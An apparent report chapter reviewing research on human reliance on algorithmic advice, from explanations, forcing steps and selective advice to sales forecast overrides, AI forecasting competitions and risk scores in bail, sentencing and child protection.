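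Earlier studies had found that explanations improved decisions, but only when the AI was more accurate than both the people alone and the joint decisions. In one that Zhang and colleagues discuss, the AI was 87% accurate and people were 51% accurate. With such an AI, anything that persuades people to accept more advice will help. Under the rule for people who can't tell right advice from wrong, following 10% more of it would add 7.4 points of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations, using bars that showed how each fact about a person affected the prediction. They found no benefit, but only nine people saw the bars.

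An explanation may fail to reduce overreliance because checking it takes as much effort as doing the task. If an AI answers a question about a passage and explains its answer in a paragraph, the reader may need as long to check the paragraph as to read the passage. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this effort against what they gain by being right. They tested this in five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI.

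On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance because checking an explanation saved a lot of work. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more, and so did higher pay for right answers. In the last experiment, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand or that came with hard mazes.

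Checking an AI's answers is worth less when the AI is more accurate. Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents and the AI is wrong 20% of the time. A check that catches and corrects every error is then worth 2 cents per case. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the same check is worth 0.2 cents. Someone who weighs this gain against the effort of checking will stop checking unless explanations become ten times easier to check or errors lose them much more money.

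Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched people think aloud while using a language model to answer factual questions, then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as they had in the older studies. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

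Both findings fit the idea that explanations help when they make answers easy to check. A reader can open a source, and can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject. Developers can add sources to every answer, but they can't rely on wrong answers containing contradictions.

### Making people think first

A forcing step is a change in procedure that interrupts a quick decision, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three such steps. In the first, people had to decide before seeing the AI's advice. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

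The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals and explained its suggested replacements. The table gives the results for the ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the two rows above it.

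| | No AI | Advice with explanation | Advice with explanation and forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right when the advice was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing steps made people follow wrong advice less often, and only slightly reduced their right answers when the advice was right. The steps therefore did more than make people sceptical. Accuracy rose by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the advice was wrong but fell by 5 points on the rest, so overall accuracy barely changed.

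If these rough figures held for other models, forcing steps would raise accuracy when the advice was right less than about 79% of the time and lower it above that. With advice that was right 90% of the time, they would lower accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points. Forcing steps also didn't undo all the harm from bad advice. On the meals where the AI was wrong, people with forcing steps were right 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI.

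The forcing steps could also slow users down. A radiologist who waited 30 seconds for advice on each of 100 scans would spend 50 minutes waiting. Participants rated the system as more complex with the steps, and those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A hospital that chose a design by asking doctors which they preferred might therefore pick the one that least protected them from following wrong advice.

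Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing steps helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped other people. The difference was clear when an answer counted as right only if both ingredients were the best choice. When the advice was wrong, the two groups improved almost equally at choosing the ingredient to remove, by 21 and 17 points.

### Advising only when it is likely to help

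A developer can train a second model to decide when to show people advice, instead of helping them to judge it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, did this for predictions of whether a criminal defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release. They started with 6,250 unaided predictions by 250 people about defendants whose later behaviour was known. An existing algorithm was more accurate than the person in a third of these cases. They trained a random forest to recognise such cases from the facts about the defendant, the algorithm's estimate and the person's estimate.

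In the experiment, 1,096 people recruited online each estimated the risk for 50 defendants, in steps of 10 percentage points. The score in the table is 1 minus the average squared error, so higher is better.

| When people saw the advice | Participants | Score | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 258 | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 200 | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| Always, after a first estimate | 220 | 0.770 | 0.32 |
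| When the trained model expected it to help | 218 | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Exactly when it was better than their own estimate | 200 | 0.825 | 0.79 |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The second-to-last row shows that selective advice helped people more than constant advice did. The last row depends on knowing the outcomes, which nobody does in practice, but it shows how much a better selection could add.

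The trained model showed people advice in 37% of cases. The reported figures imply that about two thirds of this advice was better than the person's own estimate, compared with 42% when people saw all the advice. People also gave advice more weight when they saw less of it. Among those who saw it at random times, the ones who happened to see it less often followed it more closely. This was not enough to improve scores by itself, since people who saw advice at random times scored lower than those who always saw it.

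So only the machine became more selective. Someone who puts a weight of 0.81 on whatever advice is shown is well served only as long as the model selects good advice. If the algorithm or the defendants changed, the trained model might start showing bad advice to people who had become used to following it.

About a third of the defendants in the data violated their terms, so someone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.78. Selective advice made people more accurate than constant advice did, but by this measure they were no more accurate than someone who always answered 30%.

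Noti and Chen also report a score based on the plain error, on which people with selective advice scored 0.62 and the algorithm 0.60. But this score rewards extreme answers. Someone who always predicted 0% would have scored about 0.67, higher than any group in the experiment.

Selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. If estimates above 30% count as high risk, people given selective advice wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who did not violate their terms as high risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who did violate their terms, compared with 42%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a court weighs the two errors.

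Selective advice may preserve some of the independent judgement needed for later retraining on human decisions. People who always saw the algorithm's estimates began to imitate it even in their first estimates. The algorithm never estimated a risk of 0%, and these people almost stopped giving that estimate too. People with selective advice still estimated 0% in 11% of cases, about as often as people with no advice, and were more accurate than usual when they did.

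### Learning whom to trust from each outcome

Noti and Chen trained their model once, before the experiment. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose a method that keeps learning. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that chooses an option for each case and uses the result to adjust its later choices. Here it estimates the best answer from the facts of the case and the answers given by the person and the AI, then marks each of their answers as one to trust if it matches the estimate.

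Henrique and Santos tested three kinds of bandit algorithm on records from earlier experiments. In one experiment, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in the bowel from 504 videos. When reward points are converted to accuracy, the doctors scored 80% alone and 85% after seeing the AI's advice, and the AI scored 87%. Two of the bandits would have done better than both the doctors and the AI, at 90% and 96%, but the third would have reached only 75%, which is worse than the doctors alone.

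These figures assume that doctors would always follow the bandit's recommendations, but no doctor ever saw them. The records also contain about 17 diagnoses of each growth, and the bandit received the correct answer after every one. It may therefore have learned to recognise individual growths, which would not help with a hospital's new patients.

On Noti and Chen's data, the best bandit averaged 67.7 points out of 100 per defendant, compared with 57.8 for people who always saw the advice, but it may have done so without distinguishing between defendants. Henrique and Santos awarded points by absolute error, which favours extreme answers. The bandit's total was the same in all 100 random orderings of the data and was a multiple of 100, as it would be if it had predicted 0% for every defendant.

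A different kind of bandit did best on each of the three sets of records. One of these bandits, LinUCB, did better than people with advice on all three sets, though always answering 0% would apparently have scored slightly higher than LinUCB on the defendants. The method also needs prompt and accurate data on outcomes, which Henrique and Santos acknowledge may be delayed or missing outside experiments.

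### Choosing a method

The best method depends on how often the model is wrong and what the users know. Selective advice has the strongest experimental support, because people in a large randomized experiment made better decisions with it than with constant advice. But it requires records of what people decide without help and of the true outcomes. Forcing steps don't require these records, but they suit a model that is often wrong better than one that is rarely wrong. Confidence displays are easy to add and lead users to rely more on better advice, so they should help most where the user has information that the model lacks. A doctor who can examine the patient may gain more from them than people who saw only the same census facts as the model. Explanations are worth adding if users can check them quickly.

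None of this evidence shows that the gains would last at work. The experiments on confidence, forcing steps and selective advice used people recruited online for short tasks, and the only professionals were the endoscopists in the old records. A doctor might read her email during a compulsory 30-second wait instead of thinking about the case. She might learn that the system withholds advice when it predicts she will do well alone, and take a blank screen as confirmation of her diagnosis. If that prediction was wrong, she would be relying on the system too much even though it gave her no advice.

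## Forecasting competitions and company forecasts

Sales planners and competitive forecasters work with machine predictions for months or years, unlike the online recruits in most experiments on reliance. Their work is also suited to measuring calibration, because they state numbers, they usually learn the outcome within weeks or months, and in most cases the forecast doesn't change what happens. For example, a stranger's forecast of Tesla's car deliveries next quarter doesn't affect them. Nobody knows the outcome in advance, so a language model can't have memorized it. Metaculus (2026), which runs a website where people and AI systems forecast public events, gives this as a reason for testing AI on live questions.

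Company forecasts meet the last condition less well. A planner who expects low sales may order too little stock, which limits how much the shop can sell.

### Managers who adjust sales forecasts

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes how managers at three manufacturers and a retailer based in Britain changed sales forecasts that their software had extrapolated from past sales. Managers raised or lowered the forecasts, often in a meeting with sales and marketing staff, because they knew of a coming promotion or because the number looked wrong. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) gives detailed results for about 66,000 of these forecasts. The manufacturers' managers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, depending on the company.

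The table gives the error as a percentage of actual sales, for the forecasts that managers changed.

| Adjustment | Average error, software | Average error, adjusted | Median error, software | Median error, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |
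| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |

When the manufacturers' managers lowered a forecast, accuracy improved on every measure. When they raised one, the median error fell slightly but the average error rose, because some of the increases were far too large. Errors were also calculated as a percentage of actual sales, which makes forecasts that are too high look worse. A forecast of 200 for sales of 100 is off by 100%, while a forecast of 100 for sales of 200 is off by only 50%.

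Managers who raised the software's forecasts were usually right that the forecasts were too low, but they raised them by about twice as much as they should have. Those forecasts were typically 9.8% too low before the adjustment and 9.4% too high after it. When managers lowered forecasts, the typical error went from 14.0% too high to 2.2% too low. Fildes and colleagues attribute the difference to optimism, for example about how much a promotion will sell.

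The manufacturers' increases were in the wrong direction 34% of the time, and 43% of the time when the previous adjustment had also been in the wrong direction. If the managers had been right about a promotion and wrong only about the month, they should have done better the next time. They saw their sales figures every month, which suggests that feedback alone may not correct people.

Large adjustments were more reliable than small ones. Among upward adjustments at the manufacturers, the larger half went in the right direction 74% of the time, compared with 55% for the smaller half. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that managers need a good reason to risk a large change, whereas many small changes show only that someone has reviewed the forecast. One company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

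Overall, adjustments lowered the manufacturers' average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin write that the gain would have been over 20 points if the companies had allowed only downward adjustments. Judging by the 2006 figures, that larger number is an average over the lowered forecasts alone. Averaged over all the forecasts that managers adjusted, the gain would have been about 9 points, more than twice the actual gain.

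Some of the managers' improvement came from correcting weak software. For the products whose forecasts the retailer's staff lowered, a forecast that simply repeated last week's sales would have had an average error of 24.5%, lower than that of either the software or the staff. At the manufacturers, the same method had an error of 41.4% on the lowered forecasts, compared with 26.6% for the managers, so those managers knew something that recent sales didn't show.

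The retailer's increases look worse than they were, because its staff were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, and that number should be higher than likely sales. But they called it a forecast, so colleagues could easily have mistaken it for a prediction of likely sales.

### Staff who override prices

Managers can also override a machine's recommended action. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied the clothing retailer Zara, which built a system to recommend clearance prices. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the system raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced it elsewhere and let managers override it, expecting them to follow its recommendations because their pay depended on revenue.

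In the winter 2010 sales, managers in countries where Zara owned the shops accepted 61.0% of the pricing system's recommendations, and franchise managers accepted 46.4%. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, while the median decision was a cut of about 20%. Before the system existed, managers had cut prices whenever stock seemed unlikely to sell out by the end of the sales, and many evidently still did. They were more likely to override the recommendation the longer a product's stock would last, although a shop can earn more by leaving some stock unsold.

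Zara tried to change this by displaying the system's revenue forecast for each price, but this had no significant effect. When it added a reference point, so that managers could tell whether the revenue figure was good, franchise managers' acceptance rose by 9.5 percentage points. The result fits the experiments in which explanations helped only if people could check them easily.

Acceptance rates don't show which price would have earned more. Zara can't observe what it would have sold at the price it rejected, so measuring the value of overrides requires an experiment.

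Kesavan and Kushwaha ran a field experiment at a retailer of car parts (*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, 2020). Merchants' overrides of the retailer's automated system reduced profitability by 5.77%. The merchants did better than the system on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones, probably because a new product has little sales history for a system to learn from. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar pattern at another large retailer, where managers improved forecasts when data were scarce or conditions uncertain. They made them worse when colleagues pressured them or their incentives conflicted with accuracy.

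At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets prices and managers may lower them further. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that blocked these overrides for randomly chosen groups of products without telling the managers who proposed them. The first covered about 33,000 products and only the half of overrides that the company's software rated worst. The second covered about 650,000 products and every override.

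| Effect of blocking overrides, on products that had them | Worst-rated half | All overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | no clear change |

The 237% figure is so high partly because some groups of these products were losing money with the overrides in place. In the second experiment, blocking the better-rated half of overrides reduced profit, so those overrides had been helping. The managers follow fashion trends that the algorithm can't detect, but they have to set one discount for all countries, while the algorithm sets a separate one for each.

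Zalando could therefore use a rating it already calculates to keep the good overrides and block the bad ones. This is the reverse of Noti and Chen's selective advice, since here an automatic rating determines when the person's opinion is used. However, higher prices left more stock to clear later, and neither experiment lasted more than 15 days, which is too short to show what that cost.

### Machine help for human forecasters

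In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which a US intelligence research agency funded, volunteers forecast world events for months, and some of them could see machine forecasts. One team reported that its combined human and machine forecasts were more accurate than those of people working without the machine. The team's machine forecasts came mostly from statistical models that extrapolated a series of past data, so they were of little use for questions that had no such data.

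Schoenegger and co-authors later found that people who could consult GPT-4 while forecasting were more accurate than people who had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. But an assistant told to be overconfident and neglect base rates seemed to help about as much as one told to forecast well, so the benefit may have come from having something to argue with rather than from good advice.

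These comparisons mainly show that machine assistance improved people's forecasts. By 2026, AI systems could research and answer the questions themselves, so forecasters had to ask whether human input still improved the systems' forecasts.

### Machines against professional forecasters

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants answered questions on topics such as the price of Brent crude oil. The winning bot's developer says he spent less than 150 hours on it.

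The cup is an imperfect test of accuracy. Its human entrants may not be the best in the world, and it rewards forecasters who are close to the truth for longest, which favours bots because they can keep updating their answers. Overall ranks can also mislead. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in the spring 2026 cup. But it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

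Metaculus made a stricter comparison between January and April 2026. Ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answered 99 questions that bots also answered without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the bot team by its results on other questions, then combined each team's forecasts into one. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened / Pros' probability of what happened)

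If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the Pros give it 80%, and it happens, the bots score about −29. The bots averaged −1.25 in spring 2026, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. When the Pros gave 80% to what happened, the bots typically gave it about 65% in the earlier period and 79% in the later one.

This gap between teams is small enough to be due to chance. Individually, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot, and the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team. Combining two to ten good bots reduced the deficit to about 2 points, while combining all 173 made it larger.

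The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs its own benchmark, announced in July that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, explains that parity here means the two were statistically indistinguishable, which is a weaker claim than equality. In February, Metaculus had projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027. The September cup makes an earlier date plausible, but its human entrants were not a selected team of Pros.

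Equal scores would not show equal calibration, because Metaculus's score, like the Brier score, also rewards discrimination. *Tetlock Among the Machines* lists overconfidence and occasional mistakes in applying probability among the faults of current AI forecasters, but adds that people share these faults.

### What people still add

From the published scores, one can also estimate how a plain average of the two teams' probabilities would have scored. On any question, the average scores at least as well as the midpoint between the two teams' scores. How much better it scores depends on how much the teams disagreed, which one can estimate from the spread of the scores. The last two rows of the table are calculated this way.

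| | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 93 | 99 |
| Bots' average score against Pros | −20.0 | −1.3 |
| 95% confidence interval | −28.6 to −11.4 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Change for the bots from averaging with Pros | +10 to +15 | +0.6 to +1.5 |
| Change for the Pros from averaging with bots | −10 to −5 | −0.6 to +0.2 |

In 2025, the average of the Pros' and bots' forecasts would have been much more accurate than the bots' forecasts alone, but less accurate than the Pros'. In spring 2026, averaging would still have beaten the bots, but only by about a point, and would have made almost no difference to the Pros. By then the two teams were about equally accurate. Under the formula for the best human weight, averaging helps most in that case, provided that the two sides make different errors, but the teams' forecasts seem to have been too similar for a large gain. The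 confidence interval is more than 7 points wide, so the real benefit in 2026 could have been somewhat larger or zero.

A one-point gain may also not be worth its price. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters, the people with the best records, costs over $10,000 and takes a week. The company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes.

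Top forecasters already use AI for research, which also makes it harder to tell how much the humans contribute. One forecaster at the British company Mantic treats its AI as another professional who helps him improve his predictions. If the Pros in the Metaculus comparison used AI in a similar way, it contributed to their score, and the comparison can't show how well people forecast alone. The Mantic forecaster thinks human judgement still has an edge on questions about events years away, but nobody has had competent AI forecasters for long enough to check.

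### Forecasts that guide decisions

A government considering a vaccine mandate wants to know how many people will die with the mandate and how many without it. Forecasters call these conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best human forecasters on these questions. So even if AI matches human forecasters on ordinary questions, that doesn't settle which of them should advise the government.

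An accurate conditional forecast can still be a bad guide to decisions. Suppose voters turn to a certain party when they sense that a recession is coming. "If this party wins, a recession is more likely" would then be a calibrated forecast, even though the party's victory would have no effect on the economy. The forecast would score well in a competition, but it wouldn't help a voter who wanted to prevent the recession. Competitions also can't score the forecast for an option that nobody chose, just as Zara couldn't observe what it would have sold at the prices its managers rejected.

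Live forecasts may also affect the outcomes they predict. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane says that customers already use the company's forecasts in trading decisions, and that this probably has a small effect on markets. If enough traders followed the same forecast, they could make it come true, much as the estimates displayed on Zillow pulled house prices toward them.

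## Risk scores in courts and child protection

Kentucky's judges used to make bail decisions in a few minutes by telephone. Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court employee described the case to a judge and gave the defendant's risk level as low, moderate or high. The judge then decided whether the defendant had to pay to leave jail before trial. Most risk scores in American courts work in much the same way. A checklist turns facts such as age and previous convictions into a score, and an official who may know more about the case decides what to do.

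Courts also have the problem of selective labels, because they find out whether a released defendant came back for trial or committed another crime, but not what a jailed defendant would have done. Judges therefore learn about only one kind of mistake, since a release that goes wrong may be in the newspapers but they never find out that a person they jailed was harmless.

### Comparing decisions when outcomes are missing

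Researchers can partly work around the missing outcomes of detained defendants if a court assigns cases to judges roughly at random, because the judges then see similar defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them commit a crime or miss their trial. A lenient judge releases 80 of 100, and 19 do. If the lenient judge released everyone the strict judge would have released and ten more, then 5 of those ten committed a crime or missed their trial, a rate of 50% compared with 20% for the first 70. The calculation fails if the judges disagree about who is dangerous as well as about how many people to hold.

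An experimenter can instead randomize which defendants get a score. Suppose judges see scores for 1,000 defendants and no scores for another 1,000. Without scores, they release 560 people who behave well and 140 who don't. With scores, they release 590 and 130. Because of the randomization, about the same number of people in each group would behave well if released, so releasing 30 more of them means jailing about 30 fewer. Judges also release 10 fewer people who misbehave, so the scores prevented about 40 mistakes. Researchers can calculate this difference without knowing the total number of mistakes in either group.

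### How far judges follow the scores

In 2002 Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud. The state wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison to make room for violent offenders with longer sentences. If a defendant's score was below a cut-off, a ticked box on the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the cut-off, who received a recommendation, with those just above it, who had almost the same scores but did not. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore affected sentencing, but judges followed it in only 44% of the cases in which it appeared.

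It also failed to reduce imprisonment. Stevenson and Doleac compared changes in sentences for eligible defendants with changes for other defendants over the same years, and found no net effect. Judges had become more lenient towards people with the recommendation and harsher towards people without it. Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust evidence that fewer people reoffended. In the version published in 2024, they again report no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

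A recommendation can change judges' decisions even when the risk score stays the same. Kentucky judges already had access to risk levels when a June 2011 law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the change, using high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, as the comparison group. The recommendation raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail by 15 percentage points, from 31%.

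That still implies that judges rejected the recommendation in more than half the cases. They only had to give the court employee a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

Judges in several places have relied less on risk scores over time. Stevenson and Doleac found that the Virginia score's influence appeared to decline, and they cite a later survey in which only half of the state's judges said they always or almost always considered it. One judge told researchers that using the score was like going to a psychic. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, cite earlier research that found a similar decline in Kentucky. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) found that a new score in a large Texas county increased release without payment by 6.5% and reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months. These declines contrast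 with Malik and Manzoor's housing model, in which reliance leads to further reliance.

Judges also differ widely in how often they follow recommendations, which averages don't show. According to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the recommendations often gave factors such as criminal history more weight than the score did. Since the score already includes criminal history, some of these judges may have counted it twice.

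### Whether overrides improve decisions

Rejecting a recommendation can be sensible if the judge knows something the score leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied overrides of a bail algorithm, using differences between judges to deal with the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The judges who did better than the algorithm seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less to dramatic events. Albright cites their finding that judges become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

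"Worse" here means worse at preventing misconduct before trial, but judges may also have other aims. In Virginia, being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, while five or more previous terms in jail or prison added only 9. Yet judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 from jail or prison than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this to a long tradition of treating young people as less culpable. They estimate that introducing the score would have raised the incarceration rate of young defendants by 15 percentage points relative to older ones if judges had always followed it, compared with an actual increase of 4 percentage points.

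The researchers found no evidence that Virginia's judges departed from the score because they were better at judging risk. The departures were unrelated to a second risk estimate, which the researchers had built from court records. But those records leave out whatever a judge learned only in the courtroom, so the test could have missed some insight on the judges' part.

Other departures are harder to defend. Among Virginia defendants without the recommendation, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. In Kentucky, Black defendants gained less from the new recommendation than white defendants with identical scores. Albright finds that this was mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation.

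A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, a checklist of nine risk factors that more than 40 American counties use. Researchers gave the judge the assessment's scores and recommendation in about half of roughly 1,900 cases. This made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to defendants' later behaviour. In a later analysis, the researchers found that the recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and that the algorithm alone would have been less accurate than the judge alone.

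An algorithm can rank defendants well and still give poor recommendations, so this does not necessarily contradict Angelova, Dobbie and Yang. Someone has to decide how high a risk justifies bail, and a threshold that is too strict will impose bail on many people who would have behaved well. Kentucky's threshold, also a policy choice, recommended leniency in 90% of cases, although judges had been lenient in only 32%.

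### The same task in a laboratory

Green and Chen (2019) studied how people use a risk score when they have almost no other information. They recruited 1,156 people online to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. Each participant assessed 40 cases. The outcomes were known because all the defendants had been released and all the loans granted. The sample therefore left out defendants whom judges had kept in jail.

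The table shows average scores, calculated as 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better.

| What participants saw | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Algorithm's estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Algorithm's estimate, after making their own | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm's estimate, then the outcome of each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

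The algorithm's estimate helped people in both tasks, but they would have done better by copying it. Noti and Chen later reanalysed the third row for defendants, the arrangement that worked best. In 36% of predictions, the person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's, and in 32% of those cases the final estimate was worse than the first. The advice therefore made about 12% of all predictions worse.

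Learning the outcomes made people less accurate, unlike in Li and Steyvers' experiment with coloured dots. Many participants moved their estimates towards 0% or 100% after the first outcome, apparently because each defendant either broke the terms or didn't. But a single violation doesn't show that an estimate of 30% was wrong. Judges who hear about one released defendant's crime could make the same mistake.

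In nine of ten combinations of task and display, participants also failed to rely more on the algorithm when it was more accurate. This was hard to do because the accuracy of each estimate depended on the outcome. An estimate of 30% scores 0.91 if the defendant behaves and 0.51 if he doesn't, and nobody can predict which without information that the algorithm lacks. Participants saw only the five facts about each defendant that the algorithm used, plus race and gender, so their failure shows little about whether a judge who has met the defendant would know when to rely on the algorithm.

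The racial differences are more worrying because extra information can't explain them. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than people's unaided estimates, participants who were simply shown it gave it a weight of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. Asking participants to make their own estimate first reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.07.

### A fault in a child-protection score

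Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have much more information. They listen to callers who suspect child abuse or neglect, and they can look up the family's records before deciding whether to send someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the county would later remove the child from home or receive another call about the child. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the screen labeled an investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject it.

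The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding the model wrong data, often zeros where a family had a record. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the scores they were shown. The study covers 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, including calls from before the tool was introduced. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off.

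The workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but the rate rose from 58% to 71% for families whose correct score was high enough for a mandatory investigation. However, they did not simply follow the displayed score. When it was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, they investigated almost 60% of calls, compared with about 30% of other calls with the same displayed scores. Families who should have had a mandatory investigation were about equally likely to be investigated whatever the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

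Workers were less consistent in correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake, so they rejected a larger share of the mistaken ones. But below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear correction of overestimates.

Investigators' later decisions suggest that the workers had good reasons to consider more than the score. Among investigated families with displayed scores from 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. However, opening a case is also a human decision, and nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families they didn't investigate.

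This is strong evidence that the workers kept using their own judgement, but it doesn't show that they noticed the fault. A worker who reads a family's troubling record will be more inclined to investigate, whether or not she suspects the score is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score.

The corrected score, which is the standard in this comparison, is also only a prediction. And because the fault was unplanned and studied only afterward, the study can't establish which features of the system protected families. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the workers had access to the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Workers hired later might rely on the score more.

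### Recommendations as defaults

People may follow a recommendation without believing it. In a model by McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), a recommendation acts as a default, and rejecting it has its own downside. A judge might fear an audit, for example, or expect more blame for a mistake if she ignored the advice. People then follow recommendations more than the information in them justifies. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation, as Noti and Chen's system did for a different reason.

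Albright uses a similar model for bail. A judge releases a defendant without money bail if

chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct to the judge < chance of detention under money bail × cost of detention to the judge

Suppose half the defendants who get money bail stay in jail, and a judge receives 1 unit of criticism for each detention and 2.5 units for each release that goes wrong. She then releases people whose risk is below 20%. If a law recommends release, she can blame the legislature for a bad outcome, and the criticism she receives for it might fall to 2 units. She now releases people with risks of up to 25%, even though she has no new information about them.

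The Kentucky results support this model. Judges already had the risk levels before the new law, so if recommendations only conveyed information, the law should have changed nothing. However, the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some may previously have ignored. Albright estimates that judges were already considering them in about 81% of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases lowers the recommendation's estimated effect on defendants near the high-risk cut-off from 7.6 percentage points to 6.2.

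In Virginia, a judge could reject the recommendation for an alternative punishment without giving a written reason, because the usual sentence still complied with the state's guidelines. Judges rejected it more than half the time, as one would expect if doing so was easy. A separate score for sex offenders could only raise the maximum recommended sentence. Yet after its introduction, sentences for rape became about 24% shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from criticism for being lenient. If so, judges can treat the absence of a warning as a recommendation for leniency, even if nobody designed the score that way.

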